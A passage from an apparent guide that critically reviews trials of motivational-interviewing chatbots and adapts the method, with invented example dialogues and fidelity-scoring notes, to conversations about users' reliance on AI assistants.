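*Motivational interviewing chatbot improves lifestyle in primary healthcare settings* (2026) describes a trial with 627 adults aged 45 to 75 who had high blood pressure or diabetes, or were at risk of them. At three primary care centres, researchers randomly assigned people to usual care with or without an automated MI chatbot. After 12 weeks, the chatbot group reported 576 more MET-minutes of physical activity a week and 0.27 more portions of fruit and vegetables a day than the usual-care group.

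One MET (metabolic equivalent) is the rate at which a person uses energy while sitting still. The standard scoring for the trial's activity questionnaire rates walking at 3.3 METs, so each minute of walking counts as 3.3 MET-minutes. At that rate, 576 MET-minutes is about 175 minutes of walking a week, or 25 minutes a day. The difference in diet is only about two portions a week, but the difference in exercise is surprisingly large for an app.

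The app was almost certainly scripted, with lines its designers wrote in advance. A copy of the trial's registration on trials.co, *"Health in Mobile" for Community-dwelling Individuals With Chronic Diseases*, describes short conversations with health messages and reflective questions, which users answered by choosing from a list. A generative chatbot composes each reply to fit what the user has typed, so the Hong Kong result is little evidence of how well a generative assistant would do. The result also can't show that MI was what helped, because the usual-care group had no app, and regular reminders to go for a walk might have worked just as well.

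Participants also knew which group they were in. The registration lists the investigator and the outcome assessor as blinded, but that does little to prevent bias when participants report their own exercise. After 12 weeks of messages about healthy living, the chatbot group knew which answers would look good. In the back pain trials, the average effect of MI on activity was smaller when researchers measured movement with a device.

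The researchers also analysed only 460 of the 627 people (73%). They used a "modified" intention-to-treat analysis, which leaves some people out, whereas a full one keeps everyone in the group they were assigned to, whether or not they used the treatment. If those who gave up on the app also gave up on exercise, leaving them out makes the app look better than it was. If both groups lost the same share of people and the app did nothing for those who were missing, the average benefit would fall from 576 MET-minutes to about 420 (0.73 × 576) across all 627. It would be lower still if the missing app users had become less active than the missing people in usual care.

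The trial also had many chances to produce a false positive. The registration lists 12 primary outcomes, where most trials have one or two, and its dates show that the researchers registered the trial almost three months after it began. If an app did nothing and the 12 measures were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The measures overlap, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%. MedPath's *Health in Mobile*, a later copy of the registration, lists a ladder of readiness to change first among the primary outcomes, while the paper's abstract begins with exercise and diet.

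People who used the app as intended improved more, which the researchers interpreted as a dose–response relationship. But conscientious people could simply be more likely both to use the app and to exercise. Among people who were inactive at the start, the benefit was 537 MET-minutes, slightly less than the overall average, so there is no sign that the app worked best for them. Systolic blood pressure fell by about 5 mmHg among participants with hypertension. This may be the most interesting result, because blood pressure is harder to exaggerate than exercise, but it comes from an exploratory analysis of one subgroup.

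The researchers report that the effects lasted until the nine-month follow-up, which would be impressive because the benefits of MI usually fade. However, according to the registration, the usual-care group would get the app once the first group had finished with it. If that happened, there was no comparison group without the app at nine months.

### Readiness for a vaccine

A trial with a more active comparison group had weaker results. *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant* (2025) describes 177 adults in Hong Kong who had refused COVID-19 vaccines or had accepted them only under pressure, for example from an employer. The researchers randomly assigned 91 of them to a five-week online programme and 86 to weekly WhatsApp messages with links to government websites. Each week, the programme offered a lesson and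 a structured MI dialogue led by Auricle, a chatbot that analysed what people typed. Both groups took weekly quizzes.

The main outcome was vaccine hesitancy, scored from 10 to 50, with higher scores meaning less hesitancy. After the programme, the two groups averaged 31.9 and 31.2, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The secondary outcomes looked better at first. The table gives the standardised mean differences (SMDs), with statistically significant ones in bold.

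| Outcome | Just after the programme | Three months later | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness to be vaccinated | **0.52** | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Confidence in vaccines | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Trust in government information | **0.54** | 0.13 | 0.20 |

The results in bold barely reach significance, with p-values of 0.048 and 0.049. According to the paper, the analysis excluded the top 30% of outliers, which is unusual and makes borderline results harder to trust.

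Readiness rose by 0.95 points in both groups on a scale from 0 to 10. The chatbot group went from 2.65 before the programme to 3.60 six months after it, while the comparison group, which received only links and quizzes, went from 2.44 to 3.39. Without the comparison group, the researchers could have reported the chatbot group's rise as a lasting gain from the programme.

People also gave Auricle more encouraging answers than they gave the researchers. In the final week, they rated their readiness at 7.5 on average when the chatbot asked, but the average on the researchers' questionnaire after the programme was 4.5. Some of the gap may be due to dropouts, who would be missing from the chatbot's figure. But people had also just finished a conversation designed to motivate them, and may have wanted to give the answer it encouraged. If the user with the shirts tells an assistant that their confidence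 is 8 out of 10, the designer should check that figure against what the user does next.

The trial cannot show what the MI conversations added, because everyone who talked to Auricle also took the lessons. One lesson covered the government's efforts during the pandemic, which probably explains much of the rise in trust. The outcomes did not include whether people later got vaccinated, and more than three quarters had already had three doses. Participants were about as satisfied with the programme as with the links. One said the conversations were too long and seemed "stuck in an infinite loop".

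### Generative chatbots for smoking, diet and alcohol

Generative chatbots should be better at listening, but most studies of them are weaker. The smoking and alcohol studies below had no control group, and the diet study measured intentions instead of behaviour.

*A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (Ali, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) describes a counsellor for smokers that engineers and clinicians in Toronto built using OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They paid 106 smokers, recruited online, to have one typed conversation with it, which typically took 19 minutes. The smokers rated themselves from 0 to 10 before the conversation, straight afterwards and a week later.

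| Average rating | Before | Straight afterwards | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that they could quit | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Importance of quitting | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| Readiness to quit now | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

After a week, confidence and importance were still significantly higher than before the conversation, but readiness was not. The researchers chose confidence as their main measure because it predicts who will quit. But confidence, like change talk, may predict quitting without causing it, so raising someone's confidence may not help them stop.

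Some of the rise in confidence would probably have happened anyway. The researchers started with 159 smokers and kept mainly those who rated their confidence at 5 or below. Ratings fluctuate, so a group chosen for low scores will include some people whose confidence was unusually low that day, and the average will tend to rise when they answer again. A control group chosen in the same way would show how large this effect, called regression to the mean, was. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that payment may also have encouraged people to give pleasing answers.

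The researchers asked participants about attempts to go without smoking for more than 24 hours, both before the conversation and a week later. Such attempts are much closer to what matters than a confidence rating, but the study had no control group, so even a clear rise in attempts could not be attributed to the chatbot. People who sign up for a study about smoking and answer several surveys on it may try to stop without any counselling.

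In the sample conversation, the smoker says at the start that they want to talk about stopping. The chatbot explores their stress, what they would do with their hands, and the home decor they would buy with the money saved. The smoker asks which products help people quit only after the chatbot's closing summary. The chatbot lists patches, gum and other options, but then asks permission to discuss them. Asking permission is good practice when advice is unexpected, but the smoker had just requested it. The user with the shirts would find it tiresome if an assistant did the same to them.

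Bak, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?*, tested a chatbot built for people who were ambivalent about eating better. They used an open-source model, gave it examples from real counselling sessions, and compared it with a baseline system. People's intentions to change their diet immediately rose after they talked to the chatbot, while their knowledge and perceptions did not change. That is roughly what MI's theory predicts for ambivalent people. But people may have just been giving polite answers, and the study did not track what they ate.

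The alcohol chatbot study provides the least evidence about behaviour, because it had no follow-up to check whether anyone drank less. Recovery Research Institute's *Prompting change* describes the pilot, in which Suffoletto and colleagues asked 45 people aged 18 to 25, who had at least ten drinks a week, to talk once to a chatbot based on GPT-4. The researchers tested it on eight people, revised it, and then tested it on the other 37. Change talk as a share of relevant speech rose from 65% to 76%, though this could have been chance. People found the chatbot easy to use, but some called its replies formulaic.

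The researchers found no unsafe replies in the transcripts, which is somewhat reassuring. But if 1 in 15 conversations contained an unsafe reply, a study of 45 conversations would still have about a 4% chance of finding none. An assistant with millions of users would need a far lower rate than the researchers could confirm from this sample.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models, and current ones would probably sound less formulaic. But better conversation would not fix the studies' main weakness, their inability to separate the chatbot's effect from everything else that makes ratings rise.

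A registered trial has a much stronger design. It randomly assigns 440 smokers to two groups and gives one group an automated MI chatbot for six months, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Technology Assisted Motivational Interviewing*. MedPath's *Technology Assisted Motivational Interviewing* says that participants must send a photo of themselves giving a saliva sample and another of the test result. The test detects cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, so politeness in a smoker's answers cannot affect the result. The nearest equivalent for measuring reliance on an assistant is the assistant's record of use, though that would miss a user who had moved to a different assistant.

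Some teams also test chatbots on simulated users. Mahmood (2025), in *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Chatbot*, simulated participants in the Toronto study by giving a language model each person's characteristics. The amount of motivational language the simulated smokers used correlated moderately with that of their human counterparts (0.57), and they used 54% less of it when the chatbot confronted them. Such tests can help catch a bad counsellor before real people use it, but they cannot show whether a good one works, because simulated smokers have no real habit to change.

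### What the reviews counted

Reviews of the field show that these weaknesses are common. In *New Doc on the Block*, Karve, Calpey and colleagues (2025) searched for studies published between January 2018 and February 2025 on AI systems that delivered MI or parts of it. Of 1,001 records, 15 qualified.

| Feature | Studies out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Positive findings on feasibility or acceptability | 13 |
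| Rule-based chatbot | 9 |
| Structured check of fidelity to MI | 6 |
| System built on a large language model | 4 |
| Randomised controlled trial | 3 |
| Substantial change in behaviour reported | 3 |

Nearly every team found its system workable or well liked, which does little to distinguish a good system from a poor one. Only six of the fifteen checked in a structured way whether the system was delivering MI. If one of the other nine systems had failed to change behaviour, it would be hard to know whether the problem was MI or the way the chatbot delivered it. The review also looked at whether studies addressed safety risks, such as misinformation or inappropriate replies, and lists a lack of openness about safety as a common limitation.

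An earlier review, *Embodied Conversational Agents Providing Motivational Interviewing to Improve Health-Related Behaviors* (Mercado, Espinosa-Curiel and Martínez-Miranda, 2023), found 14 studies from 2008 to 2022 of MI delivered by human-looking characters on a screen. Four of the studies used randomised trials to measure changes in behaviour. Thirteen of the characters followed rules, and the other followed a fixed sequence. Only one of the 14 asked open questions, presumably because a program that cannot understand a free answer has to offer a list of replies. Open questions are one of MI's four main skills, so most of these systems delivered a reduced form of the method.

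Both reviews stop before the newest studies, so generative systems probably make up a larger share of the research now. The Hong Kong lifestyle trial shows that large randomised trials are possible, and the social media experiment shows that a generative model can be tested the same way.

Harm is harder to judge, because a study can detect only the kinds that it measures. The Hong Kong lifestyle trial reported no serious adverse events, which in medical research usually means death, a threat to life, a stay in hospital or lasting disability. The vaccine trial reported no injuries or adverse effects from the programme. Neither result rules out the guilt and shame that change-focused MI caused in the social media experiment. In the Toronto study, about 14% of smokers were less confident a week after talking to the chatbot than they were before. Some ratings would have fallen by chance, and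 without a control group it is unclear whether the chatbot was discouraging people.

The outcomes listed for the two Hong Kong trials and the Toronto study did not include whether people came to rely on the chatbot. Such reliance is the problem the user with the shirts asked for help with, though it might be a minor side effect for someone trying to smoke less.

### No trial on dependence on AI

No published trial appears to have tested MI, or a similar style of conversation, on people who depend on AI. Karve's group lists health behaviours including smoking, drug use, stress and diabetes management, but not AI use.

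The existing studies cover part of what such a trial would test. They show that people will discuss a habit with a chatbot for ten or twenty minutes, at least when paid, and that many feel more confident afterwards. The Hong Kong lifestyle trial suggests that automated MI can be associated with better habits over three months. These findings give a designer a reason to run a trial, but not an estimate of its results.

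A smoker can talk to a chatbot without smoking more, but a daily conversation about relying on an assistant would add at least one use of the assistant a day. The added use could cancel much of the small reduction that motivational interviewing usually achieves. Daily messages for 12 weeks could therefore help a user choose their own shirts and still leave them consulting the assistant about as often as before.

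The goals differ too. The Hong Kong app encouraged people to walk more, which is good for most people. A smoker can aim for zero cigarettes, but the user with the shirts may want to keep using the assistant for work and only stop asking it about clothes. A trial that counted only total messages could miss that success. It could also wrongly record a success if the user sent fewer messages but spent the time agonising over what to wear.

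The biggest difference between these trials and the use of AI assistants by dependent users may be the participants. The Hong Kong lifestyle trial admitted only people whose screening suggested a low risk of depressive moods, and the vaccine trial excluded anyone with a diagnosed mental disorder. These were sensible precautions, but some of the people most dependent on an assistant are distressed and have lost their human support, so results from healthier volunteers cannot show that an MI chatbot would be safe or useful for them.

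There is some precedent for treating a habit through the medium that feeds it. In the German webcam treatment, therapists met people online to help them spend less time there, and participants' hours online fell substantially. But the therapists were human and saw people by appointment, while an assistant is available at any hour, including when the user opens the wardrobe.

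## Conducting the conversation step by step

A conversation about reliance should be short, so that it doesn't become one more thing the user comes back for. The eight steps below should take fewer than ten short replies. They adapt two American manuals for counsellors who treat drinking and drug use: the Project MATCH manual and *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019), from the federal Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA).

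1. Answer the request.
2. Ask permission to raise the pattern.
3. Ask one open question.
4. Reflect both sides of the person's ambivalence.
5. Ask a scaling question.
6. Offer information, after asking what the person already knows.
7. Help the person form one concrete plan.
8. Leave the subject.

An assistant can skip steps. Someone who has already decided to change needs only the last two.

### Illustration: messages to a partner

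Ines, an invented user, pastes in a text to her boyfriend Leo, "Home by eight, eat without me, love you", and asks whether it sounds cold. She says she checks every message to him this way and hates doing it.

The assistant first answers Ines's question: "It doesn't sound cold. I'd send it as it is." Her request was reasonable, and she shouldn't have to discuss her habits to get an answer. The usual mistake at this step is to offer too much help. Three alternative versions with notes on tone, for example, would give her more to doubt.

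In the same reply, the assistant asks permission: "You said you hate checking these. Do you want to talk about that, or leave it there?" Offering to leave it there makes the question easier to refuse. In one of SAMHSA's sample dialogues, the counsellor proposes a goal, asks "is that okay?" and waits. If the assistant goes straight on to its next question, the user has no chance to refuse. An assistant can also ask too often, as the Toronto smoking chatbot did when it asked permission to give advice the smoker had just requested.

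Ines says yes, and the assistant asks, "What bothers you most about it?" As in the study of people with schizophrenia, the direction of the question shapes the reply. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Smoking Cessation* analyses 109 sessions with heart patients. The patients responded with change talk to 66% of questions about quitting, and with sustain talk to 58% of questions about carrying on. *The Language of Change Among Individuals With Mild Intellectual Disability* reports a similar pattern in treatment for substance use. Asking about the drawbacks therefore steers Ines, which is fair here because she has said she hates the habit.

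"Why do you keep doing it?" would be a worse question, because she would have to defend herself to answer it. A string of questions would be worse still. SAMHSA advises counsellors to follow each open question with at least one reflection, and preferably two or three, before asking another.

Ines writes that she feels as if she needs a translator to talk to her own boyfriend, Leo. But she adds that last month she sent him a message without checking it first, he thought she was angry, and they argued half the night. The assistant replies, "Checking has felt safer since that argument, and you'd like to talk to Leo in your own words."

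Counsellors call this a double-sided reflection. In the Project MATCH manual, Miller and colleagues recommend it because a client who hears only one side reflected may argue for the other. They prefer to join the two sides with "and" instead of "but", which keeps both in view. SAMHSA puts the wish to change second. Among the smokers, reflections about quitting drew change talk 76% of the time, somewhat more often than questions did.

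The second half of that reflection is a guess, so if Ines replies that she only wants to save time, the assistant should accept her version.

Both manuals also suggest exaggerated reflections, which are meant to make the client back down. For example, a counsellor might tell a drinker who can't imagine stopping that they have to keep drinking, whatever it does to their health. SAMHSA warns against sounding sarcastic, which is hard to avoid in typed text. Even without that risk, an assistant should not use this technique, because it would be trying to get a reaction by saying something it has no reason to believe.

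The evidence on affirmations is mixed. *Which Individual Therapist Behaviors Elicit Client Change Talk and Sustain Talk* (Apodaca, Jackson and Borsari, 2016) found that affirming was the only technique that both increased change talk and reduced sustain talk. The sample was 92 college students in single sessions about alcohol. The studies of people with schizophrenia and with intellectual disabilities found no such benefit, though they grouped affirmations with other techniques. An assistant can reasonably affirm something specific that Ines did, such as sending that message unchecked. SAMHSA advises against phrases like "I am proud of you", and Ines already looks to the assistant for approval, which is another reason to avoid them.

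### From a rating to a plan

The assistant then asks the scaling question, "From 0 to 10, how confident are you that you could send an everyday message without checking?" Ines says 4. The assistant asks why she chose 4 rather than 2, and she answers that she texts her sister all day and never checks. This is a better argument than any the assistant could have made, because it didn't know about her sister.

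The second follow-up, from *Motivational Interviewing: moving from why to how with autonomy support*, is to ask what it would take to reach a slightly higher number. Ines says she'd be at 6 if it were only shopping and train times.

The assistant can also ask for a rating of importance, which suits someone who is unsure whether the habit matters. Ines has already said that she hates the habit, so this question would make her repeat herself. If the answer is 0, there is no lower number to ask about, and the assistant should go back to listening. It also shouldn't treat any rating as a measurement, as the Hong Kong vaccine trial showed.

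It might help Ines to know that the assistant sees only the words she pastes. SAMHSA calls its method for giving information elicit-provide-elicit. The counsellor asks what the client knows and whether they want to hear more, offers a small piece of information without judgement, and asks what the client makes of it. *From Persuasion to Partnership*, an article on MI for vets, describes much the same method.

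So the assistant asks, "How well do you think I can tell how Leo will take a message?" Ines writes, "Better than me, obviously." With her permission, it adds, "I don't know what sort of day he's had or how you two joke, so you may be the better judge. What do you make of that?" By asking first, the assistant learned that Ines thought it could predict Leo's reaction better than she could, which a general warning about AI would not have revealed. If she had already known the limits of the assistant's judgement, it could have skipped the explanation.

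This step goes wrong when it feels like a quiz or when the information offered is a label. SAMHSA says there is no evidence that making clients accept a label such as "alcoholic" helps them, and that it usually causes discord. Telling Ines that she is addicted to AI would probably cause discord too.

The assistant then asks Ines what she would like to try this week. She decides to send everyday messages until Sunday without having the assistant check them. It asks what she'll do when she feels like pasting one in, and how it should respond if she does. "Remind me once, then answer," she says. The plan should cover the assistant's response because, unlike a counsellor, who is rarely present when a client is tempted to drink, the assistant will be there when Ines is tempted.

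A firm plan seems worth the effort, because in the social media experiment by Chopra and colleagues, the version that pressed hardest for one also reduced reported use most. The Project MATCH manual includes a form for such plans, with headings for the changes, the reasons, the steps, other people's help, signs of success and likely obstacles. A first step and one obstacle are enough for a chat. Miller and colleagues also advise against relying only on goals that "could be accomplished through general anesthesia", such as stopping or avoiding something. Not checking messages is a goal of this kind, so Ines's plan should also include something she wants to do, such as telling Leo about her day in her own words.

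The assistant can spoil Ines's plan by writing it for her or by asking for it too early. If she responds to "What would you like to try?" with reasons why nothing will work, SAMHSA advises going back to exploring her motivation. Miller and colleagues suggest letting an undecided client put off the decision. If Ines wants to record her progress, a note on her phone is better than a daily report to the assistant.

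Finally, the assistant writes, "That's clear. Good luck with it," and stops. Project MATCH therapists booked follow-up visits for weeks 6 and 12, but following up with the assistant would mean using it again. The assistant should not offer to draft a message explaining all this to Leo, or raise the subject the next day, apart from the one reminder Ines asked for. If it can't remember earlier conversations, it should tell her so when she asks for the reminder.

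### Three replies to the same remark

Suppose Ines had instead begun with "I know it's silly, but I can't send anything to Leo until you've checked it", and pasted in a message. The assistant could reply in any of these ways.

| Refusal | Lecture | MI response |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't think I should check your messages any more. You need to trust yourself." | "Relying on AI for personal messages can weaken your confidence and make you sound less like yourself. Misunderstandings are normal, so try to cut down." | "This one reads as warm, so I'd send it. Checking settles the worry, and you sound tired of needing it. Do you want to talk about that, or leave it there?" |

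The refusal leaves Ines with an unsent message and makes a decision for her, when her difficulty is that she lets the assistant decide. Refusing would be reasonable if she had asked for it, for example with a rule that the assistant should not check messages about shopping.

Ines would probably answer the lecture by saying that the last unchecked message started a fight, and she would then be arguing for the habit. The MI response gives her nothing to argue with. It mentions her discomfort because she did, and lets her choose whether to go on.

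A reply phrased as a question can still be poor MI. Miller and colleagues compare possible responses to a drinker who admits to sometimes drinking too much but denies having a problem. One response, "Why do you think you don't have a problem?", is politer than a confrontation but still invites the drinker to argue that there is no problem. Miller and colleagues recommend reflecting both the drinker's concern and their dislike of the label.

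### Illustration: a programmer who cannot start alone

Daniel, another invented user, asks an assistant to write a feature that exports data to a spreadsheet. He adds that two years ago he would have just started, but now he can't begin anything until the assistant has written a first version.

This request is harder to answer because Daniel is asking for something he can no longer do himself. The assistant shouldn't quietly hold back the code to teach him a lesson, especially if he has a deadline. It can offer a choice: "I can write it now, or you can tell me your first two steps and I'll work from those. Which suits you today?" Daniel picks the second option and types that he would fetch the records, then write them out row by row. The assistant says this would work but points out that names containing commas will break the file.

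The assistant then asks Daniel whether he wants to talk about getting started, and he does. It asks, "What happens just before you open the chat?" Daniel says he looks at the empty file, knows the assistant would be faster, and feels stupid for trying. The assistant replies, "It's hard to justify a slow first attempt when I could give you a quick one, and you miss knowing you could do it." He rates his confidence in starting alone at 3. When the assistant asks why it isn't 1, he says he still fixes bugs without help.

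He plans to spend 15 minutes on one small task each morning before opening the assistant, writing down the steps and a first test. He can then show the assistant what he has, and it will comment on his version before offering its own. If he is still stuck after 15 minutes, he will ask for a hint.

Ines would like to stop checking most of her messages, whereas Daniel has good reasons to keep using the assistant at work and only wants to be able to begin without it. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that people who let AI do their thinking can lose both the motivation and the skill to solve problems. Daniel seems to have lost more motivation than skill, since his two steps were sound.

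### Evidence for thinking first

Well before the current assistants existed, researchers were studying ways to make people think before accepting a computer's suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs, called cognitive forcing functions. The 199 American participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time.

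In the ordinary designs, people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, they had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first and then decide whether to change it.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
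| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs helped people catch the AI's mistakes without lowering their overall performance. But people still followed nearly half of the wrong suggestions, and on those questions they did much worse than people who had no AI. The three designs didn't differ significantly from each other, so the experiment gives no reason to think that deciding first, as Daniel plans to, works better than waiting.

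The 15-minute experiment about meals also can't show whether thinking first would help Daniel keep a skill for later, which is his reason for doing it. A modern assistant would probably get his spreadsheet export right, and he would lose little by accepting its answer that morning. The result supports his plan only indirectly, by showing that small changes in when people see an answer affect how much they think.

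A gentler approach reminds people that the assistant has a point of view. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) asked 149 people in India and the United States to write two short pieces each, on subjects such as a favourite food or a request for leave. GPT-4o offered to complete their sentences as they typed. Some participants first saw a chart of the model's values, which the researchers had made by asking it questions from an international survey on topics such as family, work and religion.

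In the group that saw only this chart before writing, the AI's share of the text fell from 36% to 24%. In two other versions, people answered the survey themselves first and then saw the AI's answers, with or without a comparison to their own. Neither version reduced reliance significantly. The 20% reduction in the paper's summary is the average across all three groups.

Even the one clear result is weaker than it looks. The published statistics show that the test treated each person's two pieces as if different people had written them. If people who relied on the AI in one piece also tended to rely on it in the other, as seems likely, the result might not meet the study's own threshold for significance.

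About 60% of the pieces by people who saw only the chart contained personal details or specific reasons, compared with 39% in the group that saw no chart. A short reminder that the assistant's idea of a warm message is only one possibility might encourage someone like Ines to keep her own phrasing. The reminder takes less effort than a forced delay, but the study didn't test whether the effect lasts beyond a single sitting.

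### When the user wants something else

Many of these conversations will end at the second step, because the user says "just answer". The assistant should then answer and drop the subject, without a parting remark such as "I'm here if you change your mind".

Some users will deny that there is a problem. In an example from SAMHSA, a client says he doesn't think he's an alcoholic, the counsellor proposes a full assessment to find out, and the client decides that counselling won't help him. MI has several techniques for continuing gently after a denial, but they are meant for people who have come to a counsellor, even if a court sent them, and a person who asked an assistant about a text message hasn't. A good reply to that person is "Fair enough, you'd know better than I would", since they probably do know better.

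A contented heavy user needs even less. An assistant could probably make them uneasy by asking whether this is who they want to be, but that would create a problem in order to treat it. SAMHSA's rule about goals applies here: "It is not a change goal until the client says so."

If Ines asks outright what she should do, the assistant should tell her. Miller and colleagues consider it quite appropriate to give an opinion when asked, along with permission to disagree, though they leave the details of how to change to the client. The assistant might say, "I'd stop checking the everyday messages and keep me for the difficult ones. You know Leo, so adjust that if it doesn't fit." It shouldn't follow their suggestion of being a little "hard to get", for example by asking whether the client is sure they want to know, because that would be annoying from an assistant. Since Ines tends to defer to it,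 it could ask once which option she was leaning towards, but it should give its advice even if she doesn't say.

### Whether advice motivates people or makes them reliant

Users may well prefer an assistant that gives more advice. *Schema-Guided Response Generation using Multi-Frame Dialogue State for Motivational Interviewing Systems* (Zeng and Nakano, 2025) compared users' impressions of three MI systems built on GPT-4o. The 192 participants, recruited online, discussed their diet or anything else they wanted to change. One system imitated sample dialogues, and another followed rules learned from counsellors' transcripts. The third, which Zeng and Nakano designed, kept a structured record of the person's goals, problems and plans and used it to choose what to say next.

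| System | Sentences that advised, informed or confronted | Change talk per conversation | Share of change talk prompted by advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample dialogues | 65% | 2.9 remarks | about 80% |
| Learned rules | 31% | 2.2 remarks | 26–45% |
| Structured record | 5% | 3.9 remarks | 1–3% |

People who used the first system felt the most motivated afterwards. Zeng and Nakano call this "a typical case of AI overreliance", because these users kept asking for advice and the system kept giving it. In their view, the third system's users did more of their own thinking, even if they enjoyed it less.

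The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. When about two thirds of a system's sentences give advice or information, most of what users say will come after advice, whatever they are thinking, so the last column of the table largely depends on the first.

The study also didn't check whether the advice was good or whether anyone followed it, so it doesn't show the harm that would make this overreliance. People who wanted to eat better may have felt encouraged because they received useful ideas. Advice succeeded in the social media experiment, which somewhat supports this reading.

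However, a motivation rating taken straight after one conversation is also poor evidence of benefit. The participants were paid and had to send at least 20 messages, so some may have liked the system that made this easiest. The third system may also have been tiring to talk to, because it asked about as many questions as it offered reflections. The professional counsellors in the comparison transcripts offered nearly twice as many reflections as questions. The third system's lower ratings could therefore be due to clumsy MI, in which case they are little evidence about MI done well.

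Zeng and Nakano argue that their results repeat a trade-off from the 2021 experiment, in which designs that reduce overreliance are less popular. People in that experiment did find the forcing designs more complicated than the ordinary ones, but the differences in trust and preference could have been due to chance.

Whether the motivated users benefited depends on what they wanted to change. A person who wants to eat more vegetables can follow someone else's menu and be no worse off. Ines would also feel better after being told exactly what to do, but she wants to break the habit of asking and being told. For her, more motivation would be a good sign only if she later sent messages without asking.

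### When this method is not enough

MI assumes that the person can safely take their time. If a user mentions suicide or says they are in immediate danger, the assistant should ask directly whether they are safe now, tell them how to reach emergency or crisis services, and encourage them to contact someone nearby. It should not ask permission to raise the subject or explore both sides of the user's ambivalence.

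Delusions pose a particular problem for reflective listening. A counsellor can say "You're sure the neighbours are listening" without agreeing, and a client who sees the counsellor's face may understand that. On a screen, the same sentence can look like confirmation. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, analysed Reddit discussions about turning to AI for support. They describe reflective prompts as one way people receive that support, and a tension between validation and delusion as one of the risks. Their study doesn't show how often this happens, but the risk is a good reason not to reflect such a belief back. The assistant can acknowledge that the user is frightened, say plainly that it sees no evidence for the belief, and suggest talking to a doctor or someone they trust.

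The principle that the decision belongs to the user is difficult to apply to a child. An adult may choose to ask an assistant about every message, but a ten-year-old who does so needs an adult to know about it. If there are signs that the user is a child, the assistant should be simpler and more direct, and encourage them to talk to a parent, or to a teacher or another trusted adult if the problem is at home. The trials of automated MI described earlier mostly involved adults, so they give no guidance here.

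An ordinary conversation can turn into one of these cases. Suppose Ines had answered the open question by writing that Leo throws things when a message annoys him. Having the assistant check her messages would then be a way of protecting herself, and drawing out her reasons to stop could put her in danger. The assistant should abandon the procedure, tell her that she shouldn't have to be afraid of how he reacts to a text, and offer to help her find a domestic abuse service. It should also check her messages in the meantime if she still wants that.

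## Checking that a model keeps to the method

The conversations with Ines and Daniel were invented to show suitable replies. A real model with the same instructions may lecture, ask four questions in a row or keep talking after the user has made a plan, so its developers have to check what it does. People who train counsellors face the same problem and usually solve it with a coding manual such as the MITI, which sets out rules for scoring transcripts.

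### How the MITI scores a conversation

Moyers, Manuel and Ernst (2015), in *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1*, tell coders to find out what change the counsellor is aiming for, then judge a random 20-minute segment. The coder gives four overall ratings from 1 to 5, starting from 3 and moving up or down:

- **Cultivating change talk:** how actively the counsellor encourages the client's own arguments for change.
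- **Softening sustain talk:** how well the counsellor avoids dwelling on reasons not to change.
- **Partnership:** how far the counsellor treats the client as an equal who knows most about their own life.
- **Empathy:** how well the counsellor grasps the client's point of view, including what the client means but hasn't said.

The technical score is the average of the change talk and sustain talk ratings, and the relational score is the average of the partnership and empathy ratings.

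The coder also counts ten behaviours. Affirming, seeking collaboration (for example by asking permission) and emphasising the client's autonomy count in the counsellor's favour, and confronting the client or persuading without permission counts against the counsellor. The other behaviours include questions and simple and complex reflections. The coder counts at most one reflection and one question per turn, so a model can't raise its count by putting several reflections in one reply.

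| Measure | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|
| Technical score | 3 | 4 |
| Relational score | 3.5 | 4 |
| Complex reflections as a share of all reflections | 40% | 50% |
| Reflections per question | 1 | 2 |

Suppose a conversation contains 12 reflections, 5 of them complex, and 8 questions. The reflection-to-question ratio is 12/8 = 1.5, and the share of complex reflections is 5/12, or 42%. Both count as fair under the manual's thresholds. If the coder had judged one more of the 12 reflections to be complex, the share would be 50%, which counts as good. Developers should therefore grade a model on many conversations. They should also treat the thresholds as rough guides, since Moyers and colleagues based them on expert opinion.

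Very short conversations are especially hard to score. The one with Ines contains one reflection and at least five questions, a ratio of 0.2 at best, which is far below the threshold for "fair". The remark "You said you hate checking these" doesn't count as a reflection because it only sets up a question. The one reflection is complex, so the conversation scores 100% for the share of reflections that are complex. Neither number means much, but it is reasonable to criticize the low ratio. When Ines said that she never checks her texts to her sister, the assistant could have replied "So you already trust your own words with someone close to you" before asking anything else.

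The MITI also suits only conversations that aim at a change. Moyers and colleagues say it has limited value when the counsellor deliberately stays neutral. If a user asks "Is it bad that I ask you everything?" and the assistant rightly explores both sides equally, it will lose marks for failing to cultivate change talk. A developer who rewarded high MITI scores in every conversation would train the assistant to steer people who hadn't asked for it.

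Other schemes record more. Miller's *Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC)* (2000) covers the client's speech as well as the counsellor's, but full coding takes at least three passes through a recording. *Motivational Interviewing Sequential Code for Observing Process Exchanges (MI-SCOPE)*, by Martin, Moyers and colleagues, focuses on the order of remarks, which helps researchers study what a client says straight after a question or a reflection.

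### How models score

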